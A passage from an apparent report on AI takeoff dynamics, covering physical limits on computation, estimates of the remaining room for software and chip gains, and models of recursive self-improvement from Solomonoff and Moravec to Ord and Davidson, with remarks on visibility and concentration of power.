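time = h / 4E,

where h is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. Earlier work had used the spread in the system's energy instead of the average. Since the spread can be as large as one likes for a given average, that bound didn't rule out unlimited speed.

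A system with energy E can switch back and forth between two states at most 4E/h times a second, where h is Planck's constant, but it can go through a long series of different states only half as fast. Adding one joule to a computer therefore adds at most about 3 × 10³³ operations a second. The computer holds this energy while it computes and doesn't have to use it up, whereas the Landauer limit concerns energy that turns into heat. Splitting the energy among many parts makes each part slower but leaves the total number of operations per second unchanged.

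The limit still holds, and recent research has examined which systems can reach it. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies all of them and finds that a system can't reach the limit exactly if its state is a random mixture that includes every possible state.

For storage, the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit based on the physics of black holes. Anything of radius R and energy E can hold at most

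bits = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2),

where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. For a kilogram of matter in a one-litre ball, this gives about 10⁴² bits. *Universal upper bound on the entropy-to-energy ratio for bounded systems* presents the evidence for the limit, and *Proof of the Quantum Bound on Specific Entropy for Free Fields* (1989) proves it for the simplest quantum fields, whose particles don't interact. In practice, other physics usually sets a much lower limit for ordinary matter, as Bekenstein (2014), in *Optimizing entropy bounds for macroscopic systems*, found.

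The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a computer can exchange results. Light travels 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of an H100 GPU. It takes a microsecond, or about 1,800 cycles, to cross a data centre 300 metres long, and at least 67 milliseconds to reach the other side of the world. Adding more computers doesn't speed up a task if every step depends on the one before and the data are far apart.

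### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, worked out what these limits would allow for a laptop with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By Einstein's formula E = mc², one kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. If all of this energy took part in the computation, the laptop could perform

4E/h ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

This figure uses the rate for switching between two states. For a long series of different states, it is half as large. Lloyd estimated the memory at 2 × 10³¹ bits by calculating how many states the energy could take if it were all radiation filling the litre. This estimate is far below Bekenstein's general limit.

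Nobody could build such a laptop. To use all its energy, it would have to turn all its matter into radiation at over 500 million kelvin, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Its builders would have to confine this radiation to one litre and control every part of it exactly. The computer would also have to get rid of its errors as heat. Even with one error in 10 billion operations, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's entire output. It would therefore have to run far below the maximum speed.

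Lloyd also considers ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus. A kilogram has about 10²⁵ nuclei, and each could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, for a total of 10⁴⁰. This design no longer needs an explosion, but if every operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would still give off 170 times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth. To stay below one kilowatt, it could erase only about one bit in every 3 × 10¹⁶ operations. Getting data in and out would also be slow. Reading just 10²³ bits one after another, at a trillion bits a second, would take over 3,000 years.

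Compressing the laptop into a black hole would bring its parts closer together, but the black hole would hold only about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, or five petabytes, which a data centre can store today. It would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, and physicists don't have a complete theory to determine whether anyone could read the answer from the radiation it emitted.

### Rates and totals

The limits on computation have different units, and a machine can be far from one limit while another already stops it.

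| Limit | What it restricts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer | bits erased per joule of heat, at room temperature | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Margolus–Levitin | operations per second for each joule in the machine | 3 × 10³³ |
| Lloyd's laptop | operations per second for each kilogram | 5 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Bekenstein | bits in one kilogram within one litre | about 10⁴² |
| Speed of light | delay for each metre | 3.3 nanoseconds |
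| Sunlight reaching Earth | total power | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts |
| The Sun's output | total power | 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts |

The Sun's total power output would be enough for about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bit erasures a second at room temperature. Lloyd's laptop, a theoretical one-kilogram computer, would perform about 4,000 times as many operations a second. The energy supply will therefore limit computers that erase information long before the quantum limit on speed does.

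A computer that used the Sun's whole output would also have to be enormous to shed its heat. At room temperature, it would need as much surface area as a sphere with a radius 1.7 times Earth's distance from the Sun. Even at one kilogram per square metre, this would take more material than Mars contains. Signals would take almost half an hour to cross it, so although it could process a vast number of ideas at once, it could combine results from opposite sides at most about 50 times a day.

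### Estimates of the room left

Davidson and colleagues estimated how much further software, chip technology and chip production could improve. They measured this in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute and called the result a rough research note.

| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude left |
|---|---|
| Software | about 13 |
| Chip technology of the present type | about 2 |
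| Chip technology up to the Landauer limit | about 6 in total |
| Chip production with energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
| Chip production with all the Sun's energy | about 9 more |

The figure of 2 orders of magnitude for present chips comes from Ho and colleagues, who estimated a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency. For the figure of 6, Davidson and colleagues assumed that chips now perform 10¹³ operations per joule and that each operation erases 10 bits. The Landauer limit then allows about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, 3 million times as many. They note that reversible computing might allow more.

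For chip production, they started from AI chips' share of the world's electricity, which they estimated at 0.1–0.3%. This share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy that people capture about 3,000-fold, but that would take about a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet, so it is a physical ceiling rather than a plausible plan. Together, the two increases give a factor of 300,000. The hundredfold rise in AI's share might not take long. The power of the largest AI sites has grown 2.3-fold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes less than six years.

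The software estimate is based on a comparison between AI training and human learning. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a person performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years of learning. Davidson and colleagues assumed that a future model, GPT-6, would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train and that each of its operations would be as useful as one of the brain's. Matching the efficiency of human learning would then reduce training compute by five orders of magnitude. They added another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improvements on human learning and took the midpoint of the total.

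Forethought's later model of a software intelligence explosion starts from an AI system that takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train and can do all AI research. That puts human learning four orders of magnitude ahead, with a range of two to six. The paper then lists ways in which learning could be more efficient than a person's:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| Enough data for the size of the brain | 10–100,000 |
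| Only relevant data | 3–10 |
| Better-quality data | 3–300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3–10 |
| Better learning algorithms | 3–30 |
| Better coordination than language allows | 3–10 |

These factors multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought reduced the upper figure to 10 because some of the improvements may overlap, and arrived at a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

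The largest factor in the table is also one of the most doubtful. The Chinchilla rule for language models is to train on about 20 tokens of text for each weight. If each of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ connections counts as a weight and each second of life as one token, a person gets one token for every 100,000 weights. The Chinchilla formula implies that a smaller model with more data could learn as much with about 30,000 times less compute. But nobody knows whether that formula applies to brains, and a second of sight and sound may contain far more information than one token.

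The first step is just as uncertain. If the brain's computing speed were a hundred times higher than assumed, the gap to human learning would shrink from four orders of magnitude to two. The gap would also be smaller if developers needed only 10²⁶ FLOP to train the first AI system that could do all AI research. Forethought acknowledges that gains this large would far exceed any so far. By comparison, the 700-fold saving in training a model to GPT-2's level is almost three orders of magnitude.

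These estimates also concern how much more capable a system could become with the same training compute. They don't imply that developers could train today's best system with 10¹³ times less compute. Forethought expects the limit on reducing the compute needed for a given capability to be much closer, since no method could train a human-level system with the computation that GPT-4 uses to produce a single token.

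Davidson and colleagues add these figures and estimate that there is room for about 19 orders of magnitude of growth from software and chip technology, 24 with chip production on Earth included, and 33 with all the Sun's energy. These totals are even less certain than the individual figures. The software figure starts from a future model that takes 200 times as much compute as xAI's Grok 4 did, while the hardware figures start from today's chips, so adding them counts some of the same growth twice.

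### From operations to intelligence

Physical limits on hardware also limit intelligence, as Yampolskiy argues, but nobody knows how to calculate the limit on intelligence from the limits on hardware. An H100 performs about as many operations per second as a human brain, by Forethought's estimate for the brain, yet no known program lets it do everything a brain can. The chip may lack memory or a good enough program, and we can't tell which by counting operations.

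More operations also help some tasks much more than others. An increase of 24 orders of magnitude is about 80 doublings. If each extra item doubles the work, as when a computer tries every selection from a list of numbers, that increase lets it handle only about 80 more items. Other questions depend on events in the outside world, such as a medical trial that follows patients for five years, which takes five years however fast a computer analyses the results.

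Forethought cites Ryan Greenblatt's guess that a millionfold increase in effective compute might give an AI developer 1,000 times as many automated researchers, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. The gain in capability would be about three times the gap between a typical expert at an AI company and one of the world's best. Extending the guess from six orders of magnitude to 24 or 33 would mean assuming that the same pattern holds for systems unlike any yet observed.

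### Why growth may stop far below the ceiling

Progress can stop accelerating well before it reaches even a very high physical ceiling. In Forethought's model, the return to research, r, falls by the same amount with each order of magnitude of progress and reaches zero at the ceiling. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 12 orders of magnitude away. After two orders of magnitude, r has fallen to 1 and progress stops accelerating. The remaining ten would still be possible, but each doubling would take longer than the last. If r started at 3.6, the top of Forethought's range, progress would accelerate for almost nine of the 12.

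The straight line is an assumption, and Forethought says it could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might stay high until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling, or they might collapse much earlier, for instance if most remaining improvements required experiments too large for the available chips.

Growth so far can't show where the ceiling is either. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord points out that exponential growth often turns out to be the start of an S-shaped curve. In the simplest such curve,

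growth rate of A = k × (1 − A/M),

where M is the ceiling and k is the growth rate far below it. When A is 1% of M, growth is only 1% slower than it would be without a ceiling, which nobody could detect in data on AI progress. The ceiling M could be a physical limit, but it could also be a practical one that lies far lower.

Processor clock speeds rose for decades, and by 2004 Intel was selling a chip running at 3.8 billion cycles a second, but heat then made further increases impractical. The H100 runs at about half that speed, roughly 500,000 times below the 10¹⁵ operations a second that Lloyd calculates for a single bit in ordinary matter. Chips kept improving because engineers put more processors on each one, which helps with work that can run in parallel but not with a long chain of steps that each depend on the last.

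## How each source of gain changes the speed and shape of takeoff

How abrupt a takeoff would be depends on how much each round of improvement adds and how long it takes. An AI agent can rewrite its harness in minutes, but a new chip factory takes years to build. The earliest mathematical models of takeoff assumed that AI would make computers faster, which would shorten every later round.

### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

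Suppose computers double in speed every two years and AI systems take over the research that speeds them up. After the first doubling the AI researchers work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point computers would be infinitely fast. Toby Ord uses this example to illustrate a model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985.

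The original model, from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), is less abrupt and includes money. It assumes that human computer scientists halve the cost of computing every four years, and that a developer then spends a fixed amount each year on machines that do the work of additional computer scientists. Costs fall faster as the community of people and machines grows, so the same money buys more machines every year. If one year's spending at the starting price buys as many artificial computer scientists as there are human ones, the community becomes infinitely large after about four and a half years. With a tenth of the money this takes 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes about 21 and a half.

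Most of the growth comes just before the end. In the 11-year case, the equations imply that the community needs almost ten years to grow tenfold, but only one more year to reach a hundred times its original size. Solomonoff didn't expect growth to become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations have stopped being valid, and he predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold.

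In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) first assumed that each new idea multiplies the speed of computers. He conceded that this was too optimistic, because new ideas often make old ones obsolete, so he also considered weaker feedback. In his model, computing power still became infinite in a finite time if it grew with the square of knowledge, but it grew only exponentially if it was directly proportional to knowledge.

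To find where the infinity disappears, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used the equation

rate of increase of x = x^(1 + 1/n),

where x is 1 at the start. The solution becomes infinite at time n. If time is in years, an exponent of 2 gives one year, 1.1 gives ten years and 1.01 gives a hundred. Any exponent above 1 leads to infinity eventually, but it may make little difference for a long time. With an exponent of 1.01, x is only 1.7 times as high after ten years as it would be with ordinary exponential growth.

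Both men left out that, as Ord notes, keeping up the pace of chip improvement has taken more and more researchers and capital. If each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, researchers whose speed also doubles each time still need two years for every step. The schedule also allows no time for manufacturing. By the tenth step, engineers would have to design, make and install a new generation of chips in under a day and a half. These objections rule out the four-year date, but Solomonoff's hundredfold growth could still happen over a longer period.

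### Why shorter rounds matter more than bigger ones

Equations like Moravec's treat improvement as continuous, so every small gain immediately speeds up the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord instead models separate rounds of improvement, each with its own generation time. He proves that capability has a vertical asymptote, becoming infinite at a definite date, only if the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total and capability eventually passes every fixed level.

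Capability can become infinite by a finite date only if the lengths of all the improvement rounds add up to a finite time. Otherwise, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. If the sum is finite, adding a single point per round is enough, because infinitely many rounds fit into that time. A loop that brings enormous gains every three months therefore never reaches a vertical asymptote, while a loop with small gains can reach one if its rounds get shorter fast enough.

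For example, suppose the first round takes two years. If the nth round takes 2/n² years, all the rounds together take about 3.3 years. If it takes 2/n years, the rounds also keep getting shorter, but the total time grows without limit. The first 83 rounds take ten years, and the first 12,400 or so take 20. Moravec had found essentially the same threshold. For the total time to be finite, the nth generation of machines has to be slightly more than n times as fast as the first.

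In many economic models, if growth keeps accelerating as a power of capability, capability becomes infinite in a finite time (a vertical asymptote). Ord's result shows that this depends on assuming continuous feedback. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third therefore wouldn't show that capability was heading for an asymptote.

A minimum time per round keeps capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but takeoff can still be very fast if that minimum is short. Suppose the first round takes 26 weeks, and each later round takes half as long as the one before, down to a minimum of one week. The first five rounds take about 50 weeks, and after that each round takes a week. If each round doubles capability, capability doubles about 52 times in the second year, unless some other limit prevents it. If the minimum is 13 weeks instead, capability doubles only four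 times that year.

### Slow loops, fast loops and retraining

In Ord's list of self-improvement loops, designing a better harness can take seconds, better pretraining takes months, and replacing extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, would take decades. The fastest loops probably have the least room for improvement, because an agent that keeps rewriting the harness around an unchanged model will soon run out of useful changes.

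He thinks an explosion could plausibly go through several phases. Progress would start at the exponential pace of human research, then accelerate as AI takes over and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress would settle into a faster exponential, then level off as improvements run out. Accelerating growth could therefore be a temporary transition from one exponential rate to a faster one.

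Training runs could set a minimum time for each cycle of the software loop. A better pretraining method helps only after the developer has trained a new model with it, and Chan and colleagues report that such runs can take three months or more. They found no direct evidence of how much this would slow an intelligence explosion. A developer could avoid this delay for a while by repeatedly improving an existing model through post-training, which is much quicker.

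More efficient training would also shorten training runs. Suppose each generation of researchers makes training four times as efficient. The developer could halve the length of the next run and still double its effective compute. Runs of three months, six weeks, three weeks and so on would add up to only about six months. But researchers would have to find each fourfold improvement in half the time the last one took, and their experiments would have to speed up too. Ord discusses a similar scenario from Eth and Davidson, who don't claim that such improvements could go on indefinitely. He expects training times to reach a minimum.

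The need to retrain therefore makes a takeoff within days unlikely, but it doesn't prevent acceleration. Even if every training run took three months, each new model could be a bigger advance than the last.

### Faster minds and smarter minds

Solomonoff's and Moravec's models describe computers getting faster, which does not necessarily make the programs on them smarter. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter distinguished a speed explosion, in which the same minds run faster and faster, from an intelligence explosion, in which minds become able to do things that earlier minds could not.

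Hutter imagined a society of simulated minds running on computers that keep accelerating. If their simulated surroundings sped up equally, the inhabitants would notice no change in their own lives and would see only the outside world slow down. People outside would see more and more computers but could no longer follow the society running on them. If the inhabitants lived a million times as fast as people, a minute's wait for an answer from outside would feel like almost two years to them. Even a record of what they were doing might look like noise to people outside, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random data.

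Automated AI researchers would be less isolated, because they would have to wait for training runs and chip deliveries. If they thought a thousand times as fast as people, a three-month run would seem to them to last 250 years, and the three-year construction of a factory 3,000. Even progress that looked explosive to people could feel to the researchers like mostly waiting. Speeding up their thinking further would achieve little unless they used the time to plan better experiments.

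The distinction is less sharp when there is a deadline. A mind that runs a thousand times as fast can test a thousand times as many ideas in an hour, and may solve a problem that the slower mind could not finish in time. The gain in ability depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem.

### The three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues divide AI self-improvement into three loops. In the software loop, AI systems improve algorithms, data and the other programs used to build AI. In the chip technology loop, they design better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and chips.

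They expect AI to take over software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research is entirely digital, and AI companies already have detailed records of how their staff do it. Chip research depends on physical experiments and on specialised knowledge that people outside the AI companies pass on to their apprentices. Chip production also needs advanced robots, which have developed relatively slowly. Earlier loops would probably keep running when later ones started, so the chance of acceleration rises with each loop.

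| Loops running | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Software | months, to train a new model | about 50% |
| Software and chip technology | many months, to make enough new chips | about 75% |
| All three | years, to build factories | about 90% |

These are rough judgements that assume full automation of the work and no human obstacles.

Davidson and colleagues describe three plausible scenarios. In the gradual one, AI progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024, accelerates only once all three loops are running, and eventually becomes extremely fast. In the bumpy one, software improves about a thousandfold before improvement slows, and further rapid progress has to wait for new chips and factories. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI systems find ways to shorten the delays in making chips.

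They suggest that effective compute could, as a theoretical maximum, double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as recently. Developers can already test some post-training improvements within a day, and a population of fruit flies, brains included, can double about that quickly. They acknowledge that a fly's brain, unlike a computer chip, can't run whatever program someone chooses. They also think a fast takeoff, which Bostrom described as one within minutes, hours or days, is very unlikely now that training a new model takes about three months.

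Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that predictions of this kind rest on growth assumptions with too little support. That criticism applies most strongly to the 90% figure, which is the highest of the three because of the production loop. This loop has the least direct evidence, since no robots yet build whole chip factories or copies of themselves. The 50% figure for software at least draws on measurements of past research, though these are uncertain.

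### Redesign, purchases and inference compared

A developer could improve its AI mainly by redesigning its programs, buying more chips, or using more computation on each task. In practice it would do all three at once, but each would affect the speed and shape of takeoff differently.

| | Redesign | Purchased chips | Larger inference budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per round | minutes to months | months to years | almost none |
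| Visibility to outsiders | low | high | low |
| Who gains power | possibly one company | chip owners and their suppliers | whoever can pay for the computation |
| Number of AI copies | rises if each needs less computation | rises with the number of chips | falls if the number of chips is fixed |
| Effect of a limit on new chips | indirect, through experiments | direct | stops growth once spare chips run out |

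Larger inference budgets produce gains fastest, since a company can give its best model ten times as much computation the same day. But the next gain of the same size may need another tenfold increase. If the budget can grow only as fast as the world's stock of chips, which grows 3.3-fold a year, each tenfold increase takes almost two years. A takeoff based on inference alone would start with a jump and then slow to the pace of hardware. However, the price of reaching a given capability has been falling several-fold each year, so better programs could make much larger budgets possible on the same chips.

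Doubling either the number of chips or the efficiency of the model would also double the number of copies that can run, raising Chan and colleagues' estimate for OpenAI from 20 million automated researchers to 40 million. Giving each AI researcher 100 times as much computation would cut the original 20 million to 200,000, although each would be more capable. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI does all the research, even the present pace of efficiency gains would expand this workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so 40 million may achieve much less than twice what 20 million would.

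Outsiders can easily see when a company expands its hardware. A data centre that uses a gigawatt of electricity needs a huge site, planning permission, grid connections and tens of billions of dollars. A better training method needs none of these, and companies can move chips from customers to research without building anything. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research before anyone outside knew. For instance, the public knows only from Anthropic that the share of its research and development done by AI, with people supervising only in broad terms, rose from 1% in March to 26% in August 2026. Existing laws either don't adequately cover such internal use or don't specify what companies must report. Chan and colleagues suggest standard reports on automation and the pace of progress, and Ord would add the generation times of pretraining and reinforcement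 learning.

Software progress isn't completely hidden, because companies want to sell better and cheaper products, and staff talk. But a company can delay a release. If its research were going ten times as fast as now, a model it withheld for three months could be two and a half years ahead of the public's expectations.

Faster research could also concentrate power. If everyone's research became ten times as fast, a company three months ahead of its rivals would have a lead worth 30 months of progress at today's pace. Davidson and colleagues think a software explosion would most likely happen in the United States and could leave power with one country or even one company. If progress also needed better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have influence through their chip industries. If it needed many more factories, China and the Gulf states might play a large part,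 since they can expand industry quickly.

A lead in software may be easier to lose than a lead in hardware, though. An employee who changes jobs can take an algorithm along, and rivals can train their models on a leading model's answers, but they can't copy its owner's 100,000 chips. Buying hardware doesn't necessarily spread power, since five companies already own most of the world's AI computing capacity. A software takeoff would be less concentrated if ideas leaked faster than the leader found new ones.

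If governments stopped deliveries of new AI chips, a takeoff that relied on purchases would slow down as soon as companies had installed the chips they already had. One that relied on inference could continue only until companies had moved all the chips they could spare from customers. One that relied on redesign could continue for longer, especially if the software loop could sustain itself. A lack of new chips might slow it too, mainly because researchers would have fewer experiments to learn from, but the evidence on how much this matters is mixed.

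### When hardware is waiting for software

A limit on software research without a limit on chips could make a later takeoff more abrupt. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, discuss a common argument that cheap computers as powerful as the human brain would lead to human-level AI within a few decades. If the software takes longer than that, computers will keep getting cheaper and more numerous, so the first human-level AI will have much more hardware to run on.

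Suppose human-level software arrives when all the available chips can run only one copy. The AI system then adds one researcher to the many people already at work, and its influence grows as companies add chips. If the same program arrives ten years later, after the stock of chips has grown 3.3-fold a year, the chips can run about 150,000 copies on the first day. If the budget had stayed fixed and only the price of computing had fallen, by a factor of 1.35 a year, they could run 20. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg's summary of a talk on the paper, concludes that an early takeoff is likely to be slower and more predictable than a late one.

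The argument requires hardware to keep growing while the software is missing. Companies now buy chips mainly because they expect to earn money from better AI, so if software stalled for ten years, they would probably buy far fewer. More chips may also help researchers find the missing software sooner, because researchers find new methods by experimenting on the chips they have.

How many human-level researchers existing chips could run also depends on how much computation the first human-level system needs. If it needed only as much as today's models, OpenAI's existing chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers at once, so the transition could be abrupt even if human-level AI arrived without further delay. But the first system might reach that level only by reasoning for a very long time. If it needed 10,000 times as much computation for the same work, those chips could do the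 work of just 2,000 researchers, and further growth would have to come from more efficient reasoning or more chips.
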